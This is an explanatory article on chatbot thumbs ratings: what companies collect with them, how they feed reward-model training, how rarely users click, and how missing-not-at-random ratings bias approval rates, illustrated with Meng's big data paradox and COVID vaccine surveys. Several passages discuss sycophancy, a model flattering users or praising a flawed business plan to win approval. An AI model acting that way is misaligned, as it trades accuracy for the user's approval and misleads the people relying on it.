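# Thumbs-up ratings and other in-chat feedback as measures of chatbot quality

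## How in-chat ratings work and where the clicks go

In-chat ratings let people judge a chatbot's answers while they are using it, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies use these clicks to find faults, compare versions of a model and sometimes train the next one. The ratings are explicit feedback, meaning that users give them on purpose through a control built to collect them. Rephrasing a question or leaving a chat may also show what someone thought of an answer, but the company has to guess from the behavior. Most popular products now have a control for explicit feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found one in 32 of them.

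Suppose someone asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the answer looks wrong. Under the text are two icons, "Good response" and "Bad response". After clicking the second, the user can pick a reason from a list, write a comment or include files uploaded before the answer. These additions are optional, and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* tells users to press Submit only if they have added something. A rating can therefore take a single click and a second of the user's time. Google also receives the conversation in which the answer appeared.

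### What each control records

A thumb rating marks one answer as good or bad, and companies usually store other data with it. In AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, Google also stores the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the user's reasons and comments, and the model's name and settings, according to its *Feedback* policy. Emoji reactions offer a few more options than thumbs but are easier to misread, since a laughing face can mean that the user enjoyed a joke or found a mistake ridiculous.

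A comment box is the most informative control because users answer in their own words, but for the same reason it takes the most work to use. Some products prompt users to give one rating for a whole conversation, but Frik and colleagues found that products offered this much less often than a rating of a single text answer.

The remaining form of feedback is a choice between two answers. ChatGPT sometimes writes two replies to the same message and asks "Which response do you prefer?" The useful record is both answers and the user's choice. An irritated user quoted the question in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, and reported deleting the chat whenever the question appeared. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) document in *Constraining Participation* an earlier kind of comparison. In May 2023, users who had ChatGPT regenerate an answer could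 mark the new one as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, the thumbs-down form, which had opened with an empty text box, prompted users with categories of complaint.

The design of these forms affects the feedback companies receive. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, companies almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. The preset reasons always covered the quality of the output, such as its relevance, accuracy or tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Complaint counts by category therefore partly reflect which categories the company offered.

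Users may also be unsure what a thumb rates. Frik and colleagues showed a prototype form to 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the text just generated or to the whole feature. Some of those who had to report a serious harm skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, because they assumed the thumbs were only for voting. The sample was small and came from a shopping site, but the ambiguity seems likely to be worse in a chatbot, where one thumb may cover six paragraphs when only one has a problem.

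### What the company receives

On all three of the best-known chatbots, a rating sends the company much more than the rating.

ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if someone who has opted out gives a response a thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training after separating it from the user's ID. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the chat.

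Gemini collects chats from furthest back when a user submits feedback. Google receives the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it in July 2026. Trained teams review the material, and Google may keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. When the Keep Activity setting is off, Google does not use future chats to improve its models unless the user submits feedback.

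Businesses get different defaults. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. In its Playground, where developers try out models, organizations can enable a thumbs-down button that, according to OpenAI, gives users the option to share the conversation up to that point. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default but makes an exception for feedback. If an employee rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic may train on the chat. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn the rating buttons off.

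When users who have opted out of training rate a response, then, they also consent to the company using the conversation. This makes the feedback far more useful to the company, since a thumbs-down without the conversation would be nearly impossible to diagnose. It also gives careful users a reason not to rate responses in chats about money or illness. It is unclear how many users know this.

### Four uses for a click

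Finding faults is the least demanding use of ratings. A single thumbs-down with its transcript can lead an engineer to a broken link or a dangerous recipe, even if nobody else rates anything, because a person can read the answer and check whether the complaint is valid. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

Tracking quality over time requires many ratings, which are usually summarized as an approval rate, the number of thumbs-ups divided by all thumbs given. If users leave 800 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs in a week, the approval rate is 80%, regardless of how many answers got no thumb. The response rate, which is the share of answers that receive any rating, can be tiny. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google, reported a response rate of about 0.6% of turns.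 When the approval rate drops, the model may have become worse, users may have asked harder questions, or different users may have started clicking.

An A/B test removes some of that doubt. The company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of the product and compares the results over the same period. Because the assignment is random, the groups should contain about the same mix of people and questions, so a clear difference in thumbs must come from the versions. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a launch and looks at thumbs, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Such a test can show that version B gets more approval than version A, but whether B is the better chatbot depends on how well approval measures quality.

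The fourth use is training, where clicks start to change the chatbot they were meant to measure. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training models with human feedback, that some applications train directly on their customers' preferences, while others use them only to evaluate models against each other.

### From a judgment to a trained model

A chatbot in training writes far more answers than people could ever grade. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer, and use its score in place of a human verdict. The standard recipe starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has chosen one answer and rejected the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, give the usual formula for the error that training tries to shrink:

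$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer, *y_r* the rejected one, and *r* the reward model's score. The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability, from 0 to 1, that people would prefer the chosen answer. If both answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to score the kind of answer people choose above the kind they reject.

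The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so two bad answers can make a good training pair. Lambert points out that the chosen answer often isn't correct in any absolute sense, just better than the other one on the screen.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't fit this method because it rates one answer without comparing it to another. Developers can instead train a reward model to predict the rating itself, as Wang and colleagues also did with scores on a five-point scale. They can also use an algorithm designed for single answers marked good or bad, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert mentions. But separate ratings can miss preferences that a comparison would capture. When two answers in Wang and colleagues' data had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Thumbs ratings presumably miss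 more of these preferences, since they have only two levels instead of five.

Developers then use the reward model in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes some answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, repeating this many times. If the only reward is predicted human approval, no step checks the answers against the facts. Developers can add other rewards that do, and OpenAI combines several rewards.

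Training on user feedback can help make a chatbot more accurate. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI took feedback ChatGPT users had given on non-factual answers, added labeled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent things than GPT-3.5. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the user feedback rather than the added comparisons.

### The user and the paid annotator

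Most of the human judgments behind the popular models come from paid annotators, who work under very different conditions from users. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which over 6,400 annotators judged more than 40,000 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers about science and software engineering experience to judge code. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They could search the web to check claims but could not consult a chatbot.

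The raters' written guidelines required them to score correctness and overall helpfulness on separate scales, then say which answer was better and by how much, and give a reason in 10 to 50 words. If a question rested on a false premise, they were generally supposed to prefer the answer that pointed this out.

Even under such conditions, people disagree. In the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, agreement between annotators was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying votes and the pairs the annotators could not agree on. This kind of filtering is impossible for a thumbs-down in a private chat, which has only one rater.

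A user rating a reply in a chat has no guidelines and normally sees only one answer, so any comparison is with the answer they hoped for. The user also wrote the prompt. Lambert relays a doubt, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. An annotator has no stake in hearing that a stranger's business plan is brilliant, but a user rating feedback on their own plan does.

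A user who rates an answer knows things that no annotator can find out, such as what the question was for and whether the advice worked. Users can also rate answers on topics that annotators sometimes skip. Under the guidelines for the NVIDIA data, annotators had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset contains no ratings of answers about a rash or a mortgage.

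### What a click might measure

Suppose the author of that business plan asks a chatbot whether the sales forecast is sound, and the chatbot replies that it is realistic and impressively thorough. The author presses thumbs-up. The click could be about correctness, meaning whether the forecast is realistic. It could be about usefulness, meaning whether the reply helped with the author's task, perhaps finishing the plan by tonight. It could be about pleasure, since praise is nice to read. Or it could be about long-term benefit, meaning whether the author is better off a year later, after borrowing money based on the forecast.

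A chatbot's reply can please the user and complete the task even if it is wrong and later harms them. For example, a reply that contains an error in a forecast can still help someone finish a plan and feel good about it, though the error may later do that person serious harm.

These qualities also become apparent at different times. The user feels pleasure at once, but usefulness takes minutes or days to show, and long-term benefit may take years. An answer is correct or incorrect from the start, but the user can tell only with an independent way of checking, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't have one. Users who rate an answer right after reading it do so before most of this evidence is available, and in the ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, they could not change a rating after submitting it.

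A thumbs-up can reflect an answer's correctness, its usefulness, its long-term benefit to the user, or only the pleasure of reading it, and the user doesn't indicate which. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published after the company had withdrawn an overly agreeable model, says that OpenAI was working to measure long-term usefulness and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Anyone who counts these clicks or trains models on them needs to know when they track each of these qualities.

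## Who rates answers, and how rarely

Most chatbot answers never get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The measured rate depends on whether one counts users or answers, so the same clicks can mean that 31% of users gave a rating or that under 5% of answers received one. Most published figures come from unusual settings, such as a tool for Google's own engineers or a research chatbot that Meta put online in 2022.

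### Google's coding assistant

The best-documented recent response rate comes from Cider Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code in Cider, the code editor Google's engineers use. Each reply has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* covers nine weeks of Cider Chat's logs, from March to May 2025, when more than 10,000 people used it. The researchers kept only those who had made more than 10 requests, to exclude people just trying it out, and drew 372 of them at random.

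Over nine weeks, these 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant and sent it about 36,000 messages. They rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, and those ratings fell in about 120 conversations, or 2%. The average developer sent 97 messages and left about half a rating. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most about 120 developers rated anything, and at least two-thirds never rated a reply.

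Because there were so few thumbs ratings, the researchers tried using the tone of the developer's next message as a substitute. A language model labeled each message after the first on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers treated the label as a rating of the reply just before it. The model often labeled pasted error messages as negative, so a second step separated out the developer's own words. After that step, about 7% of all messages were labeled negative and 1% positive.

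The researchers checked whether tone and thumbs agree using the 32 replies that had received both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative message. The two signals agreed more often than chance would easily explain (χ² = 7.98, p < 0.01). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, but with 32 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The check doesn't cover most thumbs, because the other 170 or so rated replies had no positive or negative message to compare with.

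In a separate check of the automatic tone labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category, and the labels matched their judgment in 75% of cases. This supports using tone as a rough guide to how developers felt, but the check didn't test the thumbs ratings.

### The same clicks, counted three ways

Meta had far more ratings to work with when it put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public website for adults in the United States. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022, all from users who had agreed to share them. Of these users, 31% gave at least one thumb. Only 19% of conversations contained one, and only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages got one, split fairly evenly between up and down. (For thumbs-up the paper gives 2.26% in a table and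 2.6% in the text.)

All three percentages are based on the same ratings. The share of users is highest because one rating in three months is enough to count someone as a rater, while the share of messages is lowest because that person's dozens of unrated messages count too. Ratings also clustered, with an average of two or three in each conversation that had any.

The rate may have fallen after the launch. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced the chatbot, reports that users had liked 4.0% of 9,197 messages from the larger version, the one Xu and colleagues studied. The novelty may have worn off, though the two samples may not cover the same kind of user.

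BlenderBot's users rated answers about eight times as often as Google's developers did, perhaps because they visited the site to try out a chatbot, while the developers were trying to get code to run. A study that collects feedback as part of its design can get a much higher rate. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, or 86.5%. This is not strictly a response rate, because participants gave feedback once per completed analysis and an analysis could run over several conversations. The paper treats it as a cautious lower bound.

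| Setting | Share of users who rated | Share of conversations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Cider Chat, 2025 (*Reading Between the Lines*) | at most about 32% | 2% | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 (Xu and colleagues) | 31% | 19% | about 4.5% |
| Genomics agent, 2026 (*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*) | 100% (all 11) | 86.5% (feedback forms per conversation) | not applicable |

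Comparing figures within a column is only slightly safer than comparing them across columns, since the periods, the people and their reasons for using the product all differ. Some published counts can't be turned into a rate. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) reports that 332 learners gave their opinion of AI-written comments on their work, and that learners completed 568 lessons. Dividing 332 by 568 gives 58%, but this isn't a response rate because it divides people by lessons.

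Figures from two large companies are lower still. Meta reported a rate of about 0.1% for Love reactions on the Meta AI assistant, and Tencent counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions. Each figure covers only one kind of reaction, so the rate for all feedback must be at least somewhat higher.

Another figure, that 1–3% of users give feedback, deserves less trust than it gets. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) states it as fact and cites *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2024 guide on the blog of Nebuly, a software vendor. Neither paper measured the rate. The wording also changed between sources, from users "willing to provide" feedback to users who provide it. A share of users is also hard to interpret without a time period, because the longer the period, the more people will have clicked at least once.

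### Why so few people click

Rating an answer takes about a second, so effort alone can't explain rates this low. *Reading Between the Lines* attributes them to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. A developer wants to use a good answer or replace a bad one, and clicking a thumb helps with neither.

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea from organizational psychology that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to justify the time, thought and social awkwardness. The researchers interviewed 16 chatbot users, mainly about the corrections people type into a chat. Many just repeated or rephrased a failed request, which one user put down to "sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or fixed the answer by hand. Some could tell that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why.

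A user who types a correction may get a better answer, but a satisfied user has no need to type anything. This may be why the developers at Google sent seven negative messages for every positive one. A thumbs-down usually gets the user nothing in return. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that even among people who had written comments to OpenAI through ChatGPT's feedback form, only 11% had received any follow-up.

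Some people don't know that they can give feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, five of whom had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. The five included school teachers and retired people, and four of them said they hadn't known that feedback was possible. Prompting people more often would fix this, but Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment with recommender systems as evidence that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied.

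Where the benefit is this small, the people who still click are likely to have strong feelings or a habit of rating.

Star ratings on shopping sites often have a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star reviews, a smaller group of one-star reviews and few in between. One common explanation is that delighted or furious buyers have more reason to write a review than buyers who find a product adequate. Buyers also tend to choose products they expect to like, which helps explain why five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews. Thumbs ratings have no middle option, so chatbot users with lukewarm opinions have even less reason to respond.

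The same thing may happen with chatbots, but the evidence is thin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, used 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% of them with a thumbs-up. It notes that these users selected themselves and may have rated mostly the answers that were notably helpful or bad. Wang, Li and colleagues likewise write that people who give feedback often hold extreme opinions. These suspicions are reasonable, but neither paper tested them by asking a random sample of users about answers they hadn't rated.

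There is better evidence that some people are more in the habit of giving feedback than others. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) measured how often users of a video service reported the recommended videos they saw as unwanted. About 60% of users reported fewer than one in 1,000, while 3.9% reported at least one in 100. The paper suggests that most people skip a video they dislike because reporting it takes several clicks. A chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are easier to reach, but the clusters of ratings in BlenderBot conversations also suggest that some people rate much more than others.

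A few habitual raters can easily supply most of the ratings. Suppose 1,000 people each receive 100 answers. Five of them rate every second answer, which makes 250 ratings, and the other 995 rate an average of one answer in 1,000, which makes about 100. The response rate is 0.35%, and five people have supplied over 70% of the ratings.

### A survey of 526 ChatGPT users

The most detailed description of people who rate answers comes from the survey that Cooper and Zafiroglu ran in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch. They advertised it on their own social media accounts, on a ChatGPT chat server and on forums for programmers and AI developers. To reach people outside these circles, they also recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Prolific users had to be fluent in English and answer two screening questions about whether they used chatbots and had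 submitted feedback. After the researchers removed incomplete and unsuitable responses, 526 people remained.

More than three-quarters of them were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men and 35% women. Many had a technical background. Before ChatGPT, 41% had used tools for AI, machine learning or data science, 27% had formal training in these fields and 21% had worked in them. About 72% used ChatGPT at least weekly.

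Survey respondents reported rating answers often. Thumbs were the most popular control, used by 76%, while 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original and 29% had written a comment. Of the 400 people who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% of answers rated at Google. Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about sessions, while Google's figure counts answers. Someone who leaves one thumb in every session of 20 answers rates every time they use ChatGPT, but rates only 5% of the answers. People may also overestimate how often they click, and the survey had no logs to check their estimates against.

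Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers recruited respondents. They were looking for users who had given feedback, and on Prolific they screened for it, so the 76% doesn't estimate how many ChatGPT users rate answers. The survey also can't show that raters are typically young men with technical training, because the respondents had chosen to answer a survey about ChatGPT, many of them on forums full of programmers, when only about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users or the subset who give feedback.

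Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more useful. People who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to have used the thumbs, though the link was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). Cooper and Zafiroglu found no significant link between thumbs and age, gender, region or technical background. Written comments, however, were more common among people who had used AI tools before. Screening people for feedback left fewer non-raters to compare with, which may have hidden other differences.

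#### Reasons for rating and not rating

The survey asked only the 152 people who had written comments why they did it. Their main reason, by a wide margin, was to contribute to AI development. Next came commenting on their particular use, reporting technical problems and suggesting features. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons. People who write to a company may well want to improve its product, but these answers don't show that people who only tap a thumb have the same purpose.

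Another 78 people had used none of the three controls and explained why:

- 27 didn't know about the option.
- 21 lacked the time or interest.
- 17 were satisfied and saw no need.
- 7 weren't sure how to do it.
- 5 gave other reasons.
- 1 was dissatisfied but doubted that feedback would help.

The 17 satisfied people show that giving no feedback can mean approval. Of those who did find the controls, 95% called giving feedback easy.

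#### What the buttons leave out

Cooper and Zafiroglu also argue that the controls limit what users can tell the company. They draw on the theory of affordances, which studies how a design makes some actions easy and others difficult or impossible. By their analysis, ChatGPT's buttons make it easy for one person to rate one answer quickly, but give users no way to discuss a problem together or complain as a group. The buttons also exclude everyone who doesn't use ChatGPT, including people about whom it gives other users false information.

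When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked for feedback on possible harms and ran a contest for detailed written reports, with $500 in credits for winners. Cooper and Zafiroglu write that feedback has since narrowed from free-form reports to text boxes to single buttons. In their view, OpenAI gave up some of the varied feedback it first sought in exchange for data that fits easily into its training process.

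The survey offers some support, since people who wrote comments seldom did so out of social or ethical concern. But it can't show that the buttons caused this. Perhaps most people care more about whether an answer worked, and would have written about the same things on a blank form. To test this, researchers would need to give similar users different forms and compare what they report.

### Countries, languages and hostile users

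There is little evidence on whether people in different countries rate differently. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that region made no significant difference to the use of thumbs, although it was linked to written comments. Their sample was poorly suited to the question because over half of the respondents lived in continental Europe, only nine lived in Asia, and the Prolific recruits all spoke fluent English. BlenderBot's data came only from adults in the United States. If a chatbot has a lower approval rate in Korean than in Spanish, a company can't tell from these studies whether the Korean answers are worse or Korean speakers are stricter raters.

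In the BlenderBot data, hostile users gave fewer ratings of both kinds than friendly users did. Xu and colleagues labeled a conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which put about a quarter of conversations in that group. Users in these conversations gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of messages and a thumbs-down to 1.6%, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% in ordinary conversations.

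The mix of raters, or of the chats they rate, can also change over time. In the Claude data, software development made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, which *Who's in Charge?* says could reflect better models or a change in what people choose to rate. The data can't show whether people were rating more or less often, because the researchers probably drew a fixed-size sample for each month. Almost every full month contains within one or two of 42,857 rated interactions, which is 600,000 divided by 14.

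### What remains unpublished

Cooper and Zafiroglu wrote that neither the number nor the characteristics of ChatGPT users who give feedback were freely available. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, none of the sources here gives the overall share of answers that users rate, how many ratings come from the most active users, or a breakdown of raters by age, country or language. Companies could publish at least the first two figures from their own logs without revealing anyone's conversations. Until they do, outsiders can't tell which users' approval OpenAI is measuring when it checks a new model's thumbs ratings before launch.

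## How missing ratings distort an average

An approval rate covers only the answers that users rated, and at Google more than 99% went unrated. If users clicked at random, the missing ratings wouldn't matter much, because a few thousand randomly chosen answers give a good estimate for a million. But satisfied and dissatisfied users may click at different rates, and a difference of less than one percentage point can move the approval rate by more than 25 points.

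Statisticians call ratings "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. This happens, for example, if people who dislike an answer are more likely to rate it than people who like it. If the decision to rate depended only on things the company records, such as the topic or the user's country, the company could correct for it. But the company has no record of whether a user who gave no rating was satisfied.

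### A formula for the bias

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers in a week, and 70% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.4% of the time, dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 1.2% of the time, and nobody clicks the wrong button. These figures are invented, but the resulting response rate of 0.64% is close to the one measured at Google.

The 700,000 satisfying answers get 2,800 thumbs-ups, and the other 300,000 get 3,600 thumbs-downs. The approval rate among these 6,400 ratings is 43.75%, although 70% of all the answers are satisfying.

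To see where the error comes from, let *Y* be 1 if an answer satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't, let *p* be the probability that the user rates it, and let *E* stand for the average over all answers, rated or not. Each answer turns up among the ratings in proportion to its *p*, so with many clicks the approval rate comes very close to *E*[*pY*] / *E*[*p*]. Subtracting the true average gives the bias:

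$$\frac{E[pY]}{E[p]} - E[Y] = \frac{E[pY] - E[p]\,E[Y]}{E[p]} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, Y)}{E[p]}$$

The numerator of the last fraction is the covariance of click probability and satisfaction. It is positive if satisfied users click more than dissatisfied ones, negative if they click less, and zero if satisfaction and clicking are unrelated. The denominator is the mean click probability, which is also the expected response rate. Because this rate is very small, dividing by it can turn a tiny covariance into a large bias.

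In the example, *E*[*pY*] is 0.7 × 0.004 = 0.0028, and the mean click probability is 0.0064. The covariance is therefore 0.0028 − 0.0064 × 0.7 = −0.00168. Dividing by 0.0064 gives −0.2625, the 26.25-point gap between 70% and 43.75%.

Collecting more ratings reduces this bias only if it brings the two groups' click rates closer together. If the company made the buttons so prominent that everyone clicked ten times as often, the ratio between those rates would still be one to three. The company would get 28,000 thumbs-ups and 36,000 thumbs-downs, and the approval rate would still be 43.75%.

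*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), a paper on surveys inside software products, gives an equivalent formula. The size of the bias is the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the gap between their average and the respondents' average. In the example, 99.36% of answers went unrated, and 70.2% of those were satisfying, compared with 43.75% of the rated ones. Because so few answers were rated, the bias is almost as large as the gap between the two groups.

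### Comparing two versions

An approval rate that is too low can still show which version of a chatbot is better, as long as click habits stay fixed, but it can misstate the size of the improvement. Suppose a new version raises the share of satisfied users from 70% to 75%. It gets 3,000 thumbs-ups and 3,000 thumbs-downs, so approval rises from 43.75% to 50%, a gain of 6.25 points instead of 5. The distortion also depends on the starting satisfaction rate. With the same click habits, an improvement in satisfaction from 90% to 95% would raise approval from 75% to 86.4%, an increase more than double the real gain.

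Now suppose the new version is no better but has a warmer tone, which leads satisfied users to click thumbs-up 0.6% of the time instead of 0.4%. Satisfaction is still 70%, but the chatbot gets 4,200 thumbs-ups and 3,600 thumbs-downs, and approval rises to 53.8%. A company choosing by approval rate would prefer this version to the one that satisfies more people.

Missing ratings can also make a better version look worse. If the version with 75% satisfaction answered so directly that people went straight back to work, and satisfied users clicked only 0.3% of the time, its approval would be 42.9%, lower than the original's.

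An A/B test doesn't remove this error. The two groups start out alike, but the version they see can affect both how satisfied they are and whether they click. Each group's approval rate then has its own bias, and the biases cancel only if they are equal. In the warm-tone example they are −26.25 and about −16.2 points, so the test shows a gain of about 10 points when the true gain is zero.

Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, studied this problem at Google for optional satisfaction surveys. They simulated 5,000 experiments with 10,000 users each, in which the new version had no effect on satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9% to 15%. The average answers of those who responded still differed by 7 points between the two versions. The simulation shows that this error can arise even with perfect randomization, but not how often it does in real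 products.

The same thing happens with measurements that don't involve opinions. *How to Measure Your App* (2020), a paper about experiments at Snapchat, describes measuring how long the app's camera takes to create an image. People who don't use the camera produce no measurement, so if a new version changes who uses the camera, the average delay can change for that reason alone.

A change in the response rate is a useful warning that missing ratings may be distorting the average, but it isn't proof, because a real improvement can also change the rate. The warm version raises the response rate from 0.64% to 0.78%, while the version that is actually better lowers it to 0.6%, because fewer users are dissatisfied and dissatisfied users are the most likely to leave a rating.

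### What 6,400 clicks are worth

With 6,400 ratings, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives about 1.2 percentage points either way. That formula assumes a random sample. For samples of any other kind, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how the error depends on the way the data were collected. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes it as a product of three factors:

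$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the sample average minus the true population average. The first factor, *ρ*, is the correlation between whether an answer gets a rating and whether it is satisfactory, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The second factor depends on *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample, and shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. The third, *σ*, is the standard deviation of satisfaction across all answers, which is zero if every answer is satisfactory and largest if half of them are.

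This is the covariance formula, rearranged and applied to actual clicks instead of click probabilities. It is exact for any sample, random or not, if the recorded values are accurate.

In the example, *f* is 0.0064, which makes the second factor 12.46, and *σ* is 0.458. For the product to equal −0.2625, *ρ* must be about −0.046, a correlation that most researchers would consider negligible.

Meng then asks how large a simple random sample would have the same expected squared error. The answer is approximately

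$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

which for the example is 3.05. The 6,400 clicks estimate the true satisfaction rate about as well as three answers picked at random, each with a reliable verdict from its user. An estimate from three answers would typically miss by about 26 points too, but sometimes high and sometimes low, so averaging many such estimates would bring the company closer to the truth. The clicks would be about 26 points too low every week.

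If the chatbot gave ten million answers and collected 64,000 clicks, those clicks would still be about as accurate as a random sample of three ratings. The conventional margin of error would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.4, but the estimate would be just as wrong. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

His own example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern in 2024. Errors in Trump's estimated share stayed within the conventional margins in states with small samples, such as Vermont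 and Wyoming, but exceeded 10 standard errors in those with the largest, such as California and Texas.

Researchers could calculate these correlations because elections reveal the true result. Meng points out that the correlation can't be estimated from the sample itself, since everyone in it responded. A company that has only thumbs ratings has no true result to compare them with, so it can't work out whether they are as informative as a random sample of three answers or three thousand.

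### The vaccine surveys

COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians another rare chance to check large surveys against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's survey collected about 75,000 per round, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos collected about 1,000.

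By May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14. The Axios-Ipsos poll was off by about 4 points, and the official figure was within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Delphi-Facebook survey had 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate was less accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people.

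The mix of respondents explains part of the error. The Delphi-Facebook survey had too many white and college-educated respondents, and its weights adjusted for neither race nor education. The Census survey adjusted for both and still overestimated by more than ten points, so something its weights didn't capture must also have mattered. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them missed the official figure, so being small wasn't enough to make a survey accurate.

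Similar errors appeared elsewhere. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that Facebook-based samples of about 25,000 in India were less accurate than a poll of about 2,700. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official rate among adults under 60, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points.

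The designers of the Delphi-Facebook survey agreed that it overestimated vaccination but objected to judging it by that alone. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue that they built it to detect changes and compare places, which it can do well if the bias stays roughly constant. By early May, its ranking of states by vaccination rate correlated at about 0.8 with the official ranking. They calculated that even in late March, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it. Meng's identity covers only the error in an average, so it can't measure how well a survey ranks states.

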